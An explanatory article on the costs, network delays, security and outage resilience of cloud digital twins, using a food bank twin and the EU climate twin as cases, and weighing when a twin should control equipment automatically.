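Omniverse may run on AI chips, but NVIDIA's *Technical Requirements* does not guarantee support on GPUs outside the RTX range. The same page lists six features that improve image quality or speed. The RTX PRO version of Blackwell has all six with the right graphics software. The B200 and B300 have two, and the H100 has one, which removes grain from images.

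The GPUs better suited to rendering a digital twin are also cheaper to rent. In *From Video to Digital Twin*, Mohapatra (2026) built a twin of a food bank and rendered parts of it on rented machines with NVIDIA's L4 and A10G graphics GPUs. These machines cost about $0.80 and $1.01 an hour, compared with a median of $3.92 for an H100. A customer whose twin needs both AI training and graphics can rent a different GPU for each and switch off whichever is idle.

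Many digital twins do not need a cloud GPU for graphics. If the scene is simple enough, the cloud can send it to a web browser, and the viewer's laptop or phone can draw it.

### Why does fast control stay near the machine?

A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so sending a reading to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away and getting a reply takes at least 10 milliseconds. Network equipment and software add to this delay. When Mohapatra sent 1,000 requests to the food bank twin from another machine in a US cloud, the median reply took 67 milliseconds and 5% took longer than 78 milliseconds.

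A delay of 67 milliseconds is short enough for displaying a freezer's temperature. But in that time a robot arm moving at two metres a second travels about 13 centimetres, which is too far if a person has stepped in front of it. A controller that corrects the arm every 10 milliseconds would miss about six corrections.

An unpredictable delay can be worse than a long but constant one, because engineers can design a controller around a constant delay. An internet connection can slow down or fail without warning, so emergency stops and other fast decisions belong in a controller beside the machine. The cloud can do slower work, such as calculating the most efficient pump speed for the next hour.

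### The food bank twin

Mohapatra's study is useful because it lists the price of each part of a small digital twin. It is an exploratory project by an independent researcher, based on a public video tour of a Central Texas Food Bank building. The food bank was not involved, and no food bank uses the result.

A commercial AI service reconstructed parts of three rooms in 3D from 20 frames of the video, for 20 cents. It failed when Mohapatra asked it to fill in the areas the camera had missed, so most of the building in the twin is a designed model. All the temperatures, door openings and forklift movements are simulated.

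In a version with real data, wireless sensors would send readings through receivers in the building, called gateways, to AWS, where a small program would pass them to a browser. The program would run only when a reading or a request arrives, so the twin would cost almost nothing when nobody is using it.

The table separates Mohapatra's estimates from the measurements. The estimates are for a 135,000-square-foot building and leave out tax, installation and staff time.

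| Item | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, forklift beacons and gateways | $2,690 once | Estimate from list prices |
| Core cloud services for 20 viewers | $12 a month | Estimate from list prices |
| Omniverse on a cloud GPU for 10 hours a week | $124 a month | Estimate from list prices |
| The same work on a smaller GPU | $35 a month | Estimate from list prices |
| A GPU that is always on | About $2,100 a month | Estimate from list prices |
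| Rendering trial | 94 minutes over seven runs | Measurement |
| Cost of the trial | $1.34 | Calculated from the measured time and list prices |
| AWS bill for the demonstration | $0.00 | Billing record, with light use and simulated data |

The core services would cost $144 a year, so the sensors are the larger expense. Installing and maintaining them would probably cost more still. AWS charged nothing for the demonstration because it stayed within the free allowance, so the bill is weak evidence for the $12 estimate.

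The $124 and $2,100 figures both come to about $2.87 an hour, and nearly all of the difference between them is payment for idle time. An always-on GPU would cost about $25,000 a year, several times the price of a top gaming card. A food bank that wanted a permanent 3D display should therefore buy a card or use the browser version.

The rendering trial cost little but ran into two problems. On an L4 machine, Omniverse crashed at startup, even when the scene was a single lit cube. The machine had a driver from NVIDIA's 595 series, but NVIDIA had tested that version of Omniverse with the 580 series. The older driver fixed the crash, but by then AWS had no more L4 machines of that type available in the region, so Mohapatra switched to an A10G.

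Six runs failed or only partly worked. The seventh produced three four-second clips of the designed building. Drawing them took 116 seconds, about 2% of the 94 paid minutes. The wasted minutes cost little at these prices, but the researcher's time would matter more to a business. The same 94 minutes on a $55-an-hour server with eight H100s would have cost about $86.

The trial also left important features untested. The forklift in the clips followed a script, and this version of Omniverse showed the rooms reconstructed from video as blank grey shapes. Mohapatra did not connect the simulated sensor feed to the scene or measure how smoothly a user could move around it. The $1.34 therefore covers only the production of three short clips, and a working Omniverse twin would cost more.

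### A climate twin needs a supercomputer

Destination Earth, a European Union programme, includes a climate twin that simulates the whole planet. Its most detailed version divides the atmosphere into cells about five kilometres across. Halving the cell width would quadruple the number of cells and require time steps about half as long, so the model would need about eight times as much computing, even with the same number of vertical layers.

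Palomas, Utrera and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and CO2 Footprint of Climate Model Intercomparison Projects*, estimated the cost of running this twin on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. Simulating one year takes 475 servers a full day:

475 servers × 24 hours = 11,400 server-hours

Each server draws an average of 900 watts, so a simulated year uses about 10.3 megawatt-hours. Palomas and colleagues based the power figure on measurements from more than 2,000 runs. To estimate the price of a run, they divided the total cost of that part of the supercomputer, €202 million, by the server-hours it should provide over five years. This gave €0.76 per server-hour, or €8,664 per simulated year. A projection from 2015 to 2040 would cost about €225,000.

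This calculation assumes that the servers are busy 80% of the time. Even an idle one draws 390 watts.

The servers in this estimate contain CPUs, not GPUs. Many climate programs were written for CPUs and need substantial changes to run well on GPUs, according to *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026). The same paper reports that the twin uses about 20 to 1,500 times as much energy as older climate models, though those models show much less detail.

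One of the twin's models can already use GPUs. Simulating 20 years with it takes about 600,000 GPU-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Renting that much time at $1.60 per GPU-hour would cost about $960,000. Each simulated year also produces more than 35 terabytes of data, which would cost about $800 a month to store on AWS.

At the upper end of computing needs, *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025) describes a simulation with cells 1.25 kilometres across. It ran on up to 20,480 GPUs and simulated about 146 days for each day of running time. If that speed required all the GPUs, simulating one year would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost $2.9 million at $2.35 per GPU-hour.

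Public supercomputers suit this work better than rented GPUs because their servers have fast links and other scientific jobs keep them busy. Demand is also steady, as the European weather centre ECMWF and its partners plan to run and develop the climate twin until June 2028, according to Science|Business. A food bank, by contrast, needs a GPU for a few hours a week, so it has no reason to own a data centre.

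### False readings, lost readings and dangerous commands

A digital twin connects the cloud to operational technology, the sensors, controllers and networks that monitor or run physical equipment. An attack through a twin can therefore spoil food, damage a pump or injure somebody, in addition to the harm that an attack on ordinary business data can do, such as revealing secrets or stopping office work.

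Even if a twin cannot control anything, false readings can mislead the people who use it. An attacker could record a freezer's normal readings and replay them while the food thaws. After repeated false alarms, staff may learn to ignore real ones. If the readings stop, staff may not notice a fault until they open the freezer door.

A twin that sends commands adds a more direct danger, because an attacker with a stolen password could run a pump too fast or switch off its cooling. A software error could do the same.

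Attackers already interfere with equipment of this kind. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Internet-accessible industrial control systems (ICS) abused by hacktivists* reports that one attacker changed water pressure values at a Canadian water facility and worsened local service. Another manipulated a fuel tank gauge and set off false alarms. A third changed the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, which could have become unsafe if nobody had noticed. In a later bulletin, the Centre found no evidence of damage at the silo and described the effects on the water supply as minor.

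The Canadian notices concern control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, and do not mention digital twins. But a poorly protected twin with permission to send commands would give attackers the same kind of access.

### How the food bank design protects its equipment

Mohapatra's twin can monitor the building but cannot control it. By the strictest definition, it is a digital shadow because data flows only one way. The public interface accepts only requests to read data. In the design for real sensors, no cloud account may send messages to a device, so even someone who took over the whole account could not change a freezer's temperature.

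The design also uses separate battery-powered sensors instead of connecting to the freezers' own controllers. The local alarms remain the ones staff should trust. The separate sensors cost a little more, but a fault in the twin cannot spread to the controllers.

The network follows NIST SP 800-82, a US government guide to protecting operational technology. The guide recommends dividing a network into zones and controlling what passes between them. It describes the Purdue model, which numbers these zones from level 0, the physical equipment, up to the business network. Level 3.5 is a buffer, known as a demilitarised zone, that stops the equipment and the outside world from communicating directly.

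| Zone | What it contains | Rule in the food bank design |
|---|---|---|
| Building floor, levels 0 to 2 | Sensors, gateways and equipment controllers | The twin uses its own sensors and does not connect to the freezer controllers |
| Buffer, level 3.5 | The connection between the floor and the internet | Only outgoing, encrypted connections |
| Cloud | Stored readings, the twin and its viewers | Viewers can read data, and nobody can send commands to a device |

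An outgoing connection can still carry replies, just as a web browser contacts a website and receives a page, so the rule against cloud messages to devices is also necessary. A more dangerous site could use a data diode, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction.

The food bank design makes one deliberate exception for sensor firmware, which occasionally needs updating. A person can approve an update that carries a valid digital signature. Anyone who stole the signing key and obtained approval could change what the sensors report, so the food bank would need to keep that key away from the account that runs the twin.

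Several measures protect the sensor readings. Each sensor has its own encryption keys or certificate, so an attacker who copies one sensor's credentials cannot impersonate another. Software can reject readings that are impossible, change too quickly or arrive too late. If a freezer seems to warm from −18°C to 10°C in one second, for example, its sensor is probably faulty.

These checks would not catch every false reading. If somebody put a sensor in a cup of ice, it would send correctly signed readings of the wrong temperature. AWS also decrypts the wireless sensors' data when it arrives, so the customer has to trust AWS at that point. Confidential computing could protect later processing, but it cannot correct a false reading.

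Most of this protection has not been built yet. Mohapatra has built the read-only interface, a limit on the number of requests and tight restrictions on what the cloud program can do. The certificates, checks on readings and buffer zone are still only planned, because the project has no real sensors. Users can open the demonstration without logging in, which is reasonable for public, simulated data. A real food bank would have to add logins and then test the whole system.

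### A cloud outage in October 2025

A failure at Amazon's cloud data centres in Northern Virginia lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Customers first had trouble with DynamoDB, a database service, for nearly three hours. Later, some of the systems that distribute traffic between servers had connection errors for more than eight hours.

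The effects spread far beyond Virginia. The messaging service Signal was unavailable for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. AWS also limited how many new virtual machines customers could start while it repaired the system. PPC Land reports that full recovery took more than 15 hours, slightly longer than AWS reports.

Mohapatra's estimate for a real food bank includes DynamoDB. If that twin had run in Northern Virginia, staff would probably have lost access to their readings from 1:48 to 4:40 a.m. Texas time. Few people would have been in the building to check the freezers, so the local alarms would have been essential. Mohapatra hosted the demonstration in another region because the account's rules did not allow the necessary services in Virginia.

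The limit on new virtual machines could also have stopped customers from starting a GPU for on-demand rendering that day. An always-on GPU might have kept working, but a food bank would have little reason to pay about $2,000 a month more to keep a 3D view available.

Simple precautions would help more. Gateways can store readings during an outage and send them later, so the record has no gap. The screen should show the age of every reading, because someone could otherwise mistake an old −18°C for the current temperature. The food bank could also run a second copy of the core services in another region for roughly $12 more a month, plus the work of keeping the copies in sync, whereas a second copy of the climate twin would need another supercomputer.

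Running extra copies of the software can also protect against smaller faults. *A Self-Healing and Fault-Tolerant Cloud-based Digital Twin Processing Management Model* (Saxena and Singh, 2025) describes a system that predicts which tasks are likely to fail and runs at least three copies of each. The system improved availability by up to 13.2% in tests with records of real computing workloads. Running three copies takes about three times the computing power, and the copies would not help in a regional outage if they all ran in the same region.

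### Should a twin control its machine?

Automatic control is most valuable when conditions change faster than people can respond. Ali and colleagues give the example of a city twin that uses live traffic data to change the timing of traffic lights. A person could not approve every change at hundreds of junctions. Airehenbuwa and colleagues describe how a factory twin can detect that two jobs need the same machine and suggest a better plan before production starts. A manager has time to check that suggestion, so the twin does not need direct control.

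A simple comparison can help an owner decide. Automatic control is worthwhile if

B > C + p × D

where B is the extra yearly benefit compared with human approval, C is the extra yearly cost of security, p is the chance of a serious failure each year, and D is the damage it would cause.

Suppose a twin could save a waterworks $20,000 a year in electricity by adjusting its pumps automatically. If it could still save $18,000 with an operator approving each change, automatic control would add only $2,000. If automatic control also required $10,000 a year in extra security, it would be a bad investment even if nothing ever went wrong.

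If conditions changed too quickly for an operator to help, automatic control would be worth the full $20,000. With the same security cost and possible damage of $500,000, it would pay only if the chance of a serious failure were below 2% a year. Few owners can estimate that chance accurately, so reducing the possible damage is usually safer.

A local controller can do this by limiting what the cloud may request. It might accept pump speeds only between 1,200 and 1,500 revolutions a minute, allow one change every ten minutes, and ignore old messages. If the connection failed, it would return the pump to a safe speed. An attacker who took over the twin could still waste electricity but not easily destroy the pump. If these limits reduced the possible damage to $50,000, automatic control would pay at any failure rate below 20% a year.

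The limits have to be in the controller, where someone with access to the cloud account cannot change them. Equipment that could injure people also needs a separate emergency stop that works without the twin.

A read-only twin is clearly the better choice for a food bank, which has little to gain from automatic control because its freezers already have thermostats and local alarms. A city with changing traffic has a stronger case for letting its twin send commands, provided that each junction enforces its own safety rules and can return to a fixed timetable. A pump's owner could start with a read-only twin and compare its recommendations with the operators' decisions for several months. If the operators nearly always agree with the recommendations but respond too late, the owner has good evidence for allowing small automatic changes.
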